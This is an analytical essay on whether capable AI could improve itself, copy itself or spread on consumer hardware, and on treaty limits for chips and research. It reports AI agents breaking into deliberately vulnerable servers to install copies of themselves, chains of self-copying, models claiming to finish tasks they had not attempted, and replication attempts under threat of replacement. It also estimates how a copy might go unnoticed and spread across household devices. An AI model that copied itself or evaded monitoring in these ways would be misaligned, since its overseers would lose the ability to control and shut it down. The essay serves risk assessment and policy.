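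Models do worse when success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Inventing a learning method involves some work that is easy to check and some that isn't. An agent can check whether a new optimiser lowers the loss, but first it has to decide which ideas are worth testing. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from early evidence that AI can't yet automate AI research and development.

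That may soon change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably overtake teams of the best human researchers during 2027. Their forecast is about a leading company's models, which would run on a gaming card only later, if at all.

### Do the gains carry over to larger models?

An AI that experiments on tiny models needs the results to hold for a model of its own size. Even a 27-billion-weight model is more than 200 times as large as the one in the speedrun.

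Some improvements do carry over to larger models. Karpathy's agent found its 20 changes on a model with 12 layers, and all of them also helped one with 24. Schmid, who reports this, cautions that it wasn't a controlled study. Both models are also small. A better example is the Muon optimiser, which people invented for the speedrun and the developers of Kimi K2 later used on a model with about a trillion weights. One of the more valuable recent improvements therefore came from experiments that a small group could run.

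Other results would mislead a researcher who could only run small experiments. Multi-query attention, which shrinks the key-value cache, looked unimpressive when its inventor tried it on small models in 2019, because they had memory to spare. It became valuable in larger models, as Josephson explains. Forethought cites the opposite case, a study in which filtering the training text helped small runs but hindered very large ones.

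Josephson and colleagues tested several methods on a model with 165 million weights. Together, three methods that work at any size reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 3.5. They estimate, mostly from published results, that methods that need a large run reduce it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. Such methods are also easier to discover on a large machine. Forethought observes that even a badly built transformer would clearly beat the older LSTM design in a big enough run, but in a small run the advantage might be too slight to notice.

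### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Suppose AI lets a research group do far more thinking for the same money, but the number of chips stays the same. The group could then think much longer about which experiments to run, design them better and learn more from each result. Its progress might speed up many times over, or it might soon run out of things to learn by thinking and have to wait for experiments to finish on the chips it has.

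Economists describe the difference with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is well above 1, more of one input can largely make up for less of the other. If it is close to 0, the scarcer input sets the pace. A standard formula that gives thinking and experiments equal weight is:

progress = (½ × thinking^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, so they looked at how strongly the companies had shifted towards it. In their first model, σ was about 2.6, which means that thinking can replace computing fairly easily. In their second, they measured computing by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the leading AI models. Those experiments had become more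 expensive as the AI models grew, and σ was about zero.

The data cover only four companies, and both estimates depend on assumptions about how companies choose their spending. Whitfill and Wu could not say which model was right. For an AI with few chips, the choice between them matters enormously. Suppose it could think as much as a large company's entire research staff, but run only a ten-thousandth as many experiments. The formula gives these results:

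| σ | Can thinking replace experiments? | Progress compared with the company |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Mostly | About 1/3 |
| 1 | Partly | 1/100 |
| 0.5 | Very little | About 1/5,000 |
| Close to 0 | No | 1/10,000 |

In the first case the small AI would be a serious competitor, and in the last it would barely move. (Tadepalli's formula for software progress is close to the second row.)

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has long doubted that computing power is a strict limit. According to Josephson, Davidson argued in 2025 that researchers can learn from small experiments what will happen in large ones. As evidence, he noted that progress hadn't slowed even though training runs had grown, so the world could run fewer of them at the largest size. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now take dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is enough to reveal many methods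 that depend on scale, but far more than a small AI would have.

Newer evidence comes from METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from speeding up further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strictest views of how much computing power limits progress. Anthropic's computing power had not started growing faster, so if it were a tight limit, the extra research labour from AI should have made little difference.

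According to the formula, if σ is 0.3, even unlimited thinking could speed up progress by only about a third, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a factor of 2. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold. That would still be possible with σ at 0.5 if AI had made the company's research labour almost six times as productive. Davidson himself thinks that computing could become a bottleneck later.

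The evidence is also difficult to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's researchers also have huge clusters for their experiments, so their experience can't show what would happen to a project with almost no computing power.

The table doesn't account for the chips a small AI needs for thinking. If its hardware for thinking and its hardware for experiments are smaller by the same factor, its progress falls by that factor too, whatever σ is. Being able to replace experiments with thought helps only an AI that gets far more useful thinking out of each chip than its competitors do.

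Today's language models running on a gaming card don't improve themselves, but Byrnes's brain-like AI might. His upper guess for the last step to superintelligence is 30 person-years of work. One card running a single copy day and night at human speed would take nearly seven years to work that many hours, and ten cards would take about eight months. These times assume that the work is mostly thinking and that any experiments are small enough to run on the same cards.

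## Whether a trained model could move to and run on hardware it finds

An AI that makes little progress on its own hardware could try to get more hardware by copying itself to other machines. This would have been easy for a seed AI of a few megabytes, but a language model has to take its weights with it. If no single machine has enough memory for the weights, several machines can share the work, but the connections between them then limit how fast the model produces text.

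### What a copy needs at each size

The table applies the memory rule to four models, with the weights stored at 4 bits. The last row assumes 5 trillion weights because Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models may have that many or more. The transfer times assume home connections of 20 to 500 megabits a second, the range in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

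| Model | Weights | Storage | Hardware that holds it | Transfer at 500 Mbps | Transfer at 20 Mbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 17 GB | One 24 GB gaming card | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 360 GB | One server with eight H100s | 1.6 hours | 1.7 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1.5 TB | Three such servers | 7 hours | 7 days |
| Frontier model (estimate) | 5 trillion | 2.7 TB | Five such servers | 12 hours | 12.5 days |

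Transfer time alone does not rule out any of these copies. A data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second would move even the largest model in about 36 minutes. On a slow home line, the same transfer would take almost two weeks, and the owner would probably notice.

Finding suitable machines is a bigger problem. Nvidia does not publish sales figures for each gaming card, but cards with at least 24 GB of memory have been on sale since 2020, and a few million sold is a reasonable guess. The world's AI computing power must be equivalent to at least 500,000 eight-card H100 servers, because Colossus 2's projected capacity of 1.1 million H100s equals about 140,000 such servers and the giant sites hold only about 27% of the world total. The number of machines could be smaller, since each newer card has the computing power of several H100s. Groups of three or five servers with fast links between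 them are mostly in data centres that belong to cloud providers and AI companies, which have security staff and paying customers for the hardware.

DeepSeek-V3 can also run on a $10,000 server with one consumer card, but few homes have a computer with that much memory.

### Splitting one model over scattered machines

Since gaming cards greatly outnumber large servers, an AI might try to combine many of them. The usual method gives each machine a group of consecutive layers. The first machine runs its layers and sends the intermediate result to the second, and so on until the last one produces a token. Then the process starts again for the next token, so every token has to cross every connection:

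time per token = computing time + number of hand-overs × delay per hand-over

Engineers can also split each layer across several cards, which shares the arithmetic better. But the cards must then combine their results within every layer, which works well only inside one server or a tightly connected cluster.

Chen and colleagues measured the network delay by splitting a model with about 30 billion weights across three RTX 5090 graphics cards, which generated 32 texts at once. The network added 10 milliseconds to each step when all three cards were in one data centre. When the cards were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, it added 58 milliseconds, more than half of the step's total time, and each step took about 1.8 times as long.

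That is a tolerable slowdown for three powerful machines in nearby states, but larger models need many more machines. Suppose each hand-over takes 50 milliseconds. DeepSeek-V3 would need at least twelve RTX 5090s, which would limit it to 1.7 tokens a second however fast the cards are. A model with 5 trillion weights would need about 85 cards and take more than four seconds per token. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers, which would take almost a day at that speed. If an owner switched off any one of the 85 computers, the model would stop until another machine had a copy of the missing layers.

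In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe software for running models on volunteers' computers. They found that each extra machine adds more delay than it saves in computing time, so their program uses as few machines as possible and avoids links between regions. It produced on average 1.58 times as much text as earlier systems of this kind, but such improvements can't remove the delay between distant machines.

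A scattered network can still produce a lot of text in total, because a machine waiting for the next part of one text can work on others. Chen and colleagues designed their system for large batches of non-urgent work. An AI could use such a network to read thousands of documents, but the network would be poorly suited to one long piece of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last.

The cheapest hardware tried so far is much slower. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied for Anthropic whether models could run on household devices. They bought 15 Android TV boxes with 4 GB of memory each, for about $55 per box, and split a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). At that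 speed, a 20,000-token answer would take about 14 hours. An RTX 5090 can produce an answer of that length from a model of similar size in about five minutes.

### Tests of the separate steps

Whether suitable hardware exists is one question, and whether a model could get itself running there is another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a set of tests for this in 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* divides autonomous replication into four abilities:

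- obtaining the model's weights from the place where its developer keeps them
- installing and running the model on new machines
- obtaining money or computing power for more copies
- keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control

AISI tested seven frontier models on the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks in an isolated environment. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% in 15 groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. Models were good at using the websites of companies that rent out computers, but they failed identity checks and had trouble getting past realistic protection for weights and setting up copies that would keep running reliably.

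These scores may overstate the models' ability, since the models had ten attempts and a real agent might get caught after one. The scores may also understate it, since some models claimed to have finished tasks that they had not attempted, or refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated. AISI designed the benchmark to detect inability. A model that fails an essential step probably can't replicate, but passing each step separately doesn't show that a model can combine them.

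### Models that copied themselves to another server

In May 2026, researchers at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested the steps together. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), they told AI agents to break into a second server, which the team had deliberately made vulnerable, and set up a working model there. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

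| Model acting as agent | Hardware it ran on | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Its provider's servers | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Its provider's servers | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | One A100 | 4 of 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | One A100 | 0 of 25 | 0% |

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. If refusals count as failures, the success rate drops to 7% for Qwen3.5-122B and 27% for Qwen3.6-27B. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results show how well a strong agent can install a model on another machine.

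Small models are improving quickly at this. The newer of the two 35-billion-weight models, which are one generation apart, succeeded in four of 31 runs, while the older one never succeeded. Among the Qwen models, the best one also needed the least memory for its weights.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and prepared three others in the United States, Finland and India. Without human help, the model copied itself to the first of these, the new copy did the same to the next, and after 2 hours and 41 minutes the model was running on all four machines. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% for the second copy in a chain and 6% for the third. At those rates, about one chain in a thousand would reach a third copy if each agent had only one attempt, though a real agent could try again.

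Most individual copies took 30 to 60 minutes, which required a fast connection. Qwen3.5-122B's files total about 119 GB, and sending them over a home line at 20 megabits a second would take 13 hours.

Qwen3.6-27B fits on a gaming card if its weights are stored at 4 bits, which Air and colleagues cite as a sign that self-copying is within reach of consumer hardware. But they ran it on an A100 with 80 GB of memory, not a gaming card. The smaller memory could matter because some failed runs ended when the agent ran out of room for text, and a card with 24 or 32 GB has less room for the key-value cache, which grows with the length of the text.

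### How realistic was the test?

Outside experts accepted the result but doubted it would carry over to real networks. In Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly". He thinks even moderate monitoring at a company would make the outcome far less alarming. He also points out that sending 100 GB through a company's network for each new copy would be very conspicuous.

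The first objection is strong, and Air and colleagues concede most of it. Each target had a single, easy weakness and none of the defences companies normally use. The agents also knew which machine to attack. On the open internet, an AI would first have to find a vulnerable server with suitable graphics cards. Air and colleagues think this would probably be the main bottleneck, and say that few servers reachable from the internet have the right hardware.

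The objection about size is weaker. Companies that own suitable servers often use them for AI and routinely move large models, so a 100 GB transfer may look like ordinary work. Smaller models also reduce the problem, since a 27-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight is about a seventh the size of the files in the study. O'Reilly's point still holds for the largest models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant, who says that something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too many resources.

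The study also leaves open whether an AI would try to copy itself without being instructed to. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which models tried to under particular pressures, such as the threat of replacement. They report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Spreading across household devices

Zhou and Freeman also tested copying on weaker hardware. They set up eight simulated Android devices, put an agent on one and told it to install a working model on the rest. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if their past rate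 of improvement continues.

Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". The agents were instructed to spread, and the devices had no passwords. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper limit for that reason. The model that succeeded is also larger than the one that needed 15 TV boxes to run. An AI that spread over such devices would have to be capable enough to work out how to use unfamiliar hardware and small enough to run on it, and no model has yet been shown to be both.

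The slow speed of these devices would also limit how fast it could spread. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If each doubling took three days, one infected device would grow to about a thousand in a month, provided there were enough vulnerable devices nearby and nobody intervened. Ordinary worms, which are small programs that copy themselves between computers, can spread much faster.

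### Could the copies keep multiplying?

In 2024, METR introduced rogue replication as a separate threat, in which AI agents obtain computing power, copy themselves and avoid being shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to the growth of such a population. The case for this conclusion depends on how widely suitable hardware is scattered. Gaming and data-centre cards belong to many owners in many countries, and nobody keeps track of most of them. A single installation needs little space or power. Copies could also work in separate groups, so finding one group would not reveal the others. Police forces have rarely managed to eliminate hacker networks entirely, even after years of effort.

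This makes it plausible that some copies would survive, but they would not necessarily become numerous. For the population to grow, each copy must on average produce more than one other before someone shuts it down. At the 6% success rate of the third step in the Palisade chains, a copy would need about 17 attempts on suitable machines to produce one successor. A better model would need fewer attempts. But as the copies multiplied, they would attract more attention, and governments could respond by controlling sales of new hardware more strictly. The copies would then be limited to ageing cards while other users bought better ones.

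METR gives rogue replication lower priority than some other threats, for good reasons. A group of rogue copies would need much more ability or hardware than today's models have before it could cause a disaster. An AI with that much ability might be more dangerous inside the company that made it, where it could have access to a large cluster and the company's systems. Current models may not even be able to survive on their own. METR judged that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to lead to rogue replication, and it later considered OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this is only weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

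A more specific objection is that a frontier model may not fit on the hardware that escaped copies could most easily obtain. A single eight-card server is far too small for a model with 5 trillion weights, and a model with 10 trillion would need nine of them. Newer cards have more memory, so a model of a given size would need fewer servers, but companies may use the extra memory to run larger models.

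The servers could share the work if they were in the same data centre. Suppose the model passes 32 KB from one server to the next for each token. An ordinary connection of one gigabyte a second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second, so the network would not be a serious limit. The cost isn't prohibitive either, since forty H100s rent for $80 an hour at the price DeepSeek assumed. A frontier model could therefore still run elsewhere, but only in places that have several large servers close together, which are much easier to monitor than millions of home computers.

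### Stronger models have fewer places to run

Perhaps a few million gaming PCs could each run a model like Qwen3.8 27B, but in real use it may be a year or more behind the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger but needs three large servers, and the best closed models probably need more. Splitting a model across home computers does not avoid this trade-off, because the largest models would need the most machines and run the slowest.

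A strong AI could spread a weaker model instead of copying itself. In the Palisade experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 did this on instructions by installing Qwen3.5-122B. Air and colleagues also suggest that an AI might use distillation to produce the weaker model. Either way, the model that spread would lack some of the original's ability and would not necessarily have the same goals.

Copying does not make a model more capable either. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a perfect copy does not evolve, though a program could alter the weights each time it copied them. Models can also pass on what they have learned by leaving notes for later copies. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments with small models, such notes raised the success rate on the installation task from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%. These notes help with a task the model can already do some of the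 time, and they take up almost no memory.

The trade-off also shifts as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B, which could run on a single GPU, matched GPT-5.4 in the Palisade test about two months after GPT-5.4's release. If small models keep catching up with the most capable ones this quickly, abilities that now require several large servers will soon be available on machines that millions of people own.

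## Whether a small AI matters while larger ones exist

Even if a capable AI can run on one gaming PC, companies with data centres will have more capable AIs, and many more copies of them. Some writers conclude that the small AI could do little, because its power depends on how it compares with the larger ones. Others reply that an AI needs only a certain level of ability to cause some kinds of harm, however capable other AIs are.

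Each side may be right about different tasks. An AI that trades shares competes with every other trader, so better AIs could leave it with no profits. An AI that tries to start a pandemic doesn't have to outperform anyone, though others might still stop it. A small AI would therefore find it much harder to take control of the world than to seriously damage it.

### Why the largest projects stay ahead

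*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) makes the main argument for the relative view. It defines "compute efficiency" as the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training, which rises as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. For example, training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

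Rising efficiency has two effects. It lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). It also improves the performance a given budget can buy, which helps the largest developers too (the performance effect). If a large company, a small company and an individual all want the same capability, rising efficiency lets the large company reach it first, then the small company, and finally the individual, by which time the large company has something better.

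A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 38,000 times as much computation as an RTX 4090 can do in a year. If a new method makes training ten times more efficient at every scale, both the company doing that run and the card's owner benefit tenfold, and the ratio between them stays at 38,000. The gap widens if the method works better in large runs, if the company increases its spending, or if it keeps the method secret.

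Pilz and colleagues describe how small developers could catch up once performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys almost no improvement. A dangerous ability might have a similar limit. Leading developers would then gradually lose their advantage in quality, though they could still run many more copies of their systems.

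Smaller groups may also reach some dangerous abilities before the leaders do. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar specialised tools could help people develop biological weapons. A small group could build such a tool without waiting for a large general-purpose model.

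### Opportunities that earlier AIs have already taken

Christiano adds that a small AI arriving late would enter a world that earlier AIs had already changed. In a 2022 post, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that before any AI can overpower humanity with exotic technology, slightly weaker ones will have greatly advanced research or killed people "in more boring ways". His argument implies that a late, small AI is unlikely to decide the world's fate, but not that the world is safe.

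He also expects that AIs doing what their developers intend will use up the "free energy", or unused opportunities to gain power, that a hostile AI would need to grow quickly. *Foom & Doom 1* gives the example of chips that nobody has yet hacked or secured, and that other AIs have not made more expensive to rent. Other examples are profitable businesses that nobody has started and people a skilled manipulator could still win over.

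An AI that tried to copy itself to a badly protected server, as the models in the Palisade experiment did, would have trouble if a stronger AI had already fixed the server's security flaws. It could try to rent a server instead, but it would have to outbid companies whose AIs earned more from the same hardware.

How much free energy exists also depends on how capable the AI or person looking for it is. A market may offer no easy profit to a human trader but plenty to a much more capable AI. Larger AIs will have found most of the opportunities that a less capable newcomer could see, but a more capable newcomer could find others. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that before an incredibly intelligent AI exists, a slightly worse one would already bring military capabilities almost as great. If he is right, a newcomer with a small advantage could not easily defeat the AIs that came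 before it.

### Harms that need only a fixed level of ability

Byrnes accepts that larger AIs will generally be more capable than smaller ones. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that smaller ones can still matter, because the ability to cause a pandemic or an ecological collapse depends mainly on how capable an AI is, not on how it compares with other AIs. He thinks one or a few AIs that could do science as well as von Neumann could probably arrange the release of a new deadly virus. A more capable AI elsewhere would prevent this only if someone used it for that purpose.

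Byrnes doubts that they would. He compares the problem to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which intelligent people and powerful institutions have not banned. Most aren't trying, a few have tried and failed, and some support the research. He expects owners of powerful AI to behave similarly.

Even owners who wanted to defend the world might not let their AIs do it. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) lists obstacles including people's lack of trust in AI, limited resources and kinds of attack that are much easier than defence. For example, a government might refuse to let its AI enter other countries' computer systems to remove a hostile AI, which would not need permission to enter them.

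AIs working for people will take profitable opportunities but may leave those that are illegal or would benefit nobody, which weakens Christiano's argument about free energy. No company makes money by destroying a power grid, so competition between companies would not make destroying one any harder.

An AI that depended on people for electricity and new chips would have a reason not to kill them. Byrnes thinks this reason would disappear if AI ran on very little hardware. An AI with a server, a solar panel and one remotely controlled robot might salvage parts to build a second robot, then more. He concedes that this plan would fail if controlling each robot took 10,000 powerful graphics cards. A low hardware requirement would therefore matter even if the AI had started in a data centre.

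The story also requires one robot to build another from scrap and eventually to replace its chips, which are among the hardest things to manufacture. Byrnes doesn't explain in detail how it would make them. His point about pandemics is stronger because it requires only that a harmful AI exist and nobody stop it in time.

### What could defenders do with a year?

Suppose a frontier model learns to find serious flaws in widely used software, and a model on one gaming card can do the same a year later. This roughly matches the lag in practical use that earlier evidence suggested. The year helps only if defenders can finish the necessary work in it:

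time to spare = lag − (time to notice the ability + time to build a defence + time to install it)

Say the company takes two months to discover what its model can do. It then spends three months using the model to find flaws in common programs and helping their developers fix them. Businesses and households take another six months to install the updates, which leaves one month to spare.

The company would have far more computing power for this than most attackers. One percent of Colossus 2's projected capacity is equivalent to 11,000 H100s, enough to run many copies of the model. By the end of the year, the company would probably also have a better model that could find flaws the small model would miss.

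But if the company took five months to notice the ability, the defence would be two months late. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not discover every dangerous ability before release, and that some may become known only once many people can use the model. Some equipment never gets updates. The company could also delay the defence by keeping the discovery secret or reserving its computing power for paying customers.

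The time available may also be shorter than the year it takes for the best models' capabilities to reach a single gaming card. An attacker who could afford several large servers would not have to wait for a version that fits on one card, and open models of any size trail the best models by only about four months.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and most of the world waited longer. Defenders preparing for an attack would not know which virus to expect. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model for predicting proteins may not easily find a cure for something designed with a weaker one. They think governments may need to stop models with such abilities from spreading, since a year's warning might not be enough. General preparations such as better ventilation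 and stocks of masks would help against many viruses, but they would need funding.

### A method that overtakes everything before it

The example assumes that frontier developers reach a given capability before small groups do. If a small group found Byrnes's brain-like method and used it to surpass frontier systems within months, defenders would have no head start.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagines many AIs of ordinary ability spreading around the world for five years before a more capable one arrives. He argues that the newcomer could still find opportunities the others had missed, and could then outbid or defeat them. He thinks adding several intermediate steps in ability would not prevent this, because at least one step would still be large enough for the AI that took it to overwhelm all the earlier ones. Each chip the AI captured would also give it more capacity to capture others.

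This turns Byrnes's absolute argument into a relative one, in which the small AI is more capable. The argument also depends on how quickly others can copy the method. A large company that learned of it could use thousands of times more hardware, so the newcomer would have to act first or keep the method secret. If Greenblatt is right that large clusters would reach this capability more than a year earlier, defenders might have time to prepare, though Byrnes would still doubt that they would use that time.

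### Proposals to track chips

On the relative view, governments can learn about dangerous abilities early by watching the few largest projects. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments require those projects to test their models and share the results. They think this would address the most severe risks "at least for a time", until smaller developers can build models with the same abilities.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed something much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It would stop AI development from advancing until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, possibly for decades, while allowing people to go on using existing models. The draft sorts training runs by size:

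| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

The draft would also require owners to keep any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in computing power or memory in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. About fifty RTX 4090s would reach the memory limit, so the rule would affect hardly any owners of gaming PCs.

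The threshold is a compromise between safety and what inspectors could find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

These rules limit the creation of new models much more than the use of existing ones. Qwen3.8 27B probably took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would have prohibited its creation, but it would not remove the copies already on people's computers. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall published weights, so they argue that the treaty must come before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. After that, governments would also have to control the use of models, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

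### How long would the limits last?

The limits on training and hardware become less effective as methods improve, because a permitted run can produce a more capable model each year. The treaty's upper limit is a hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and 16 H100s running for a year could do about a two-hundredth of one. The same calculation as for a single RTX 4090 gives the time until either is enough to match such a run:

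| Yearly fall in computation | Basis | Until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Until a year on 16 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | NanoGPT speedrun | 10 years | 11 years |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues' assumption | 4 years | 5 years |
| 20-fold | Scher's later guess | 1.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 years | 1.3 years |

Scher published the higher estimates about a month after the draft treaty. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he says he expects a considerably higher rate for the following year than he initially did. But these are catch-up rates, and under a treaty developers would have nothing better to copy once they had caught up with existing models.

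Scher and colleagues propose to slow this process by restricting research as well as hardware. Their draft would restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and on building better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but think these are necessary because ordinary computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers and think it would be wrong to try.

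A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier work, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) has since listed 28 possible ways to check compliance. No one has tested either proposal in practice.

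Forethought argues that the ban may be less necessary than it appears. If most improvements reach their full benefit only in large training runs, capping the size of runs also limits the gains from new methods. The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume would then be too fast for a world with such a cap, and limits on chips would last longer. Forethought draws the opposite conclusion about plans to let training runs grow while slowing research, since larger runs make good methods easier to find.

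That is a reasonable argument about model design, but it leaves out much of what helps small models. Better training text made small runs considerably more efficient in Patel and Han's experiments, and distillation can help them too. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also high enough for models to keep much of the transformer's advantage. Forethought is unsure how far its argument applies to reinforcement learning. The argument therefore supports the view that chip limits would work for longer, but it doesn't show that governments could do without any restrictions on research.

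### Would chip limits stop a new method?

The draft treaty depends on powerful AI continuing to need a great deal of computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches to AI would probably need far less, and that the agreement "would not be robust to their success".

If Byrnes's forecast is right, the hardware limits might help little. He expects that training a human-level AI of the new kind would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. That is twice the level at which the treaty would require approval. But ten H100s could complete the run in about three weeks, and their owner would not have to declare them, so inspectors would have no easy way to notice an illegal run.

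Byrnes thinks that once such a method was known, tens of thousands of people or organisations could train a superintelligence. He says that knowing where the giant data centres are and what they are running would help governments only marginally. If one gaming PC is enough, he sees no way to control the technology without extreme measures such as totalitarian surveillance.

The restrictions on research could in principle stop the method from being found, and the draft allows governments to extend them to brain-inspired AI. Scher and colleagues admit that such a project might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results that discussing it is a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models encourage researchers who want to replace these models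 with something more powerful, since those researchers can present their work as the safer alternative.
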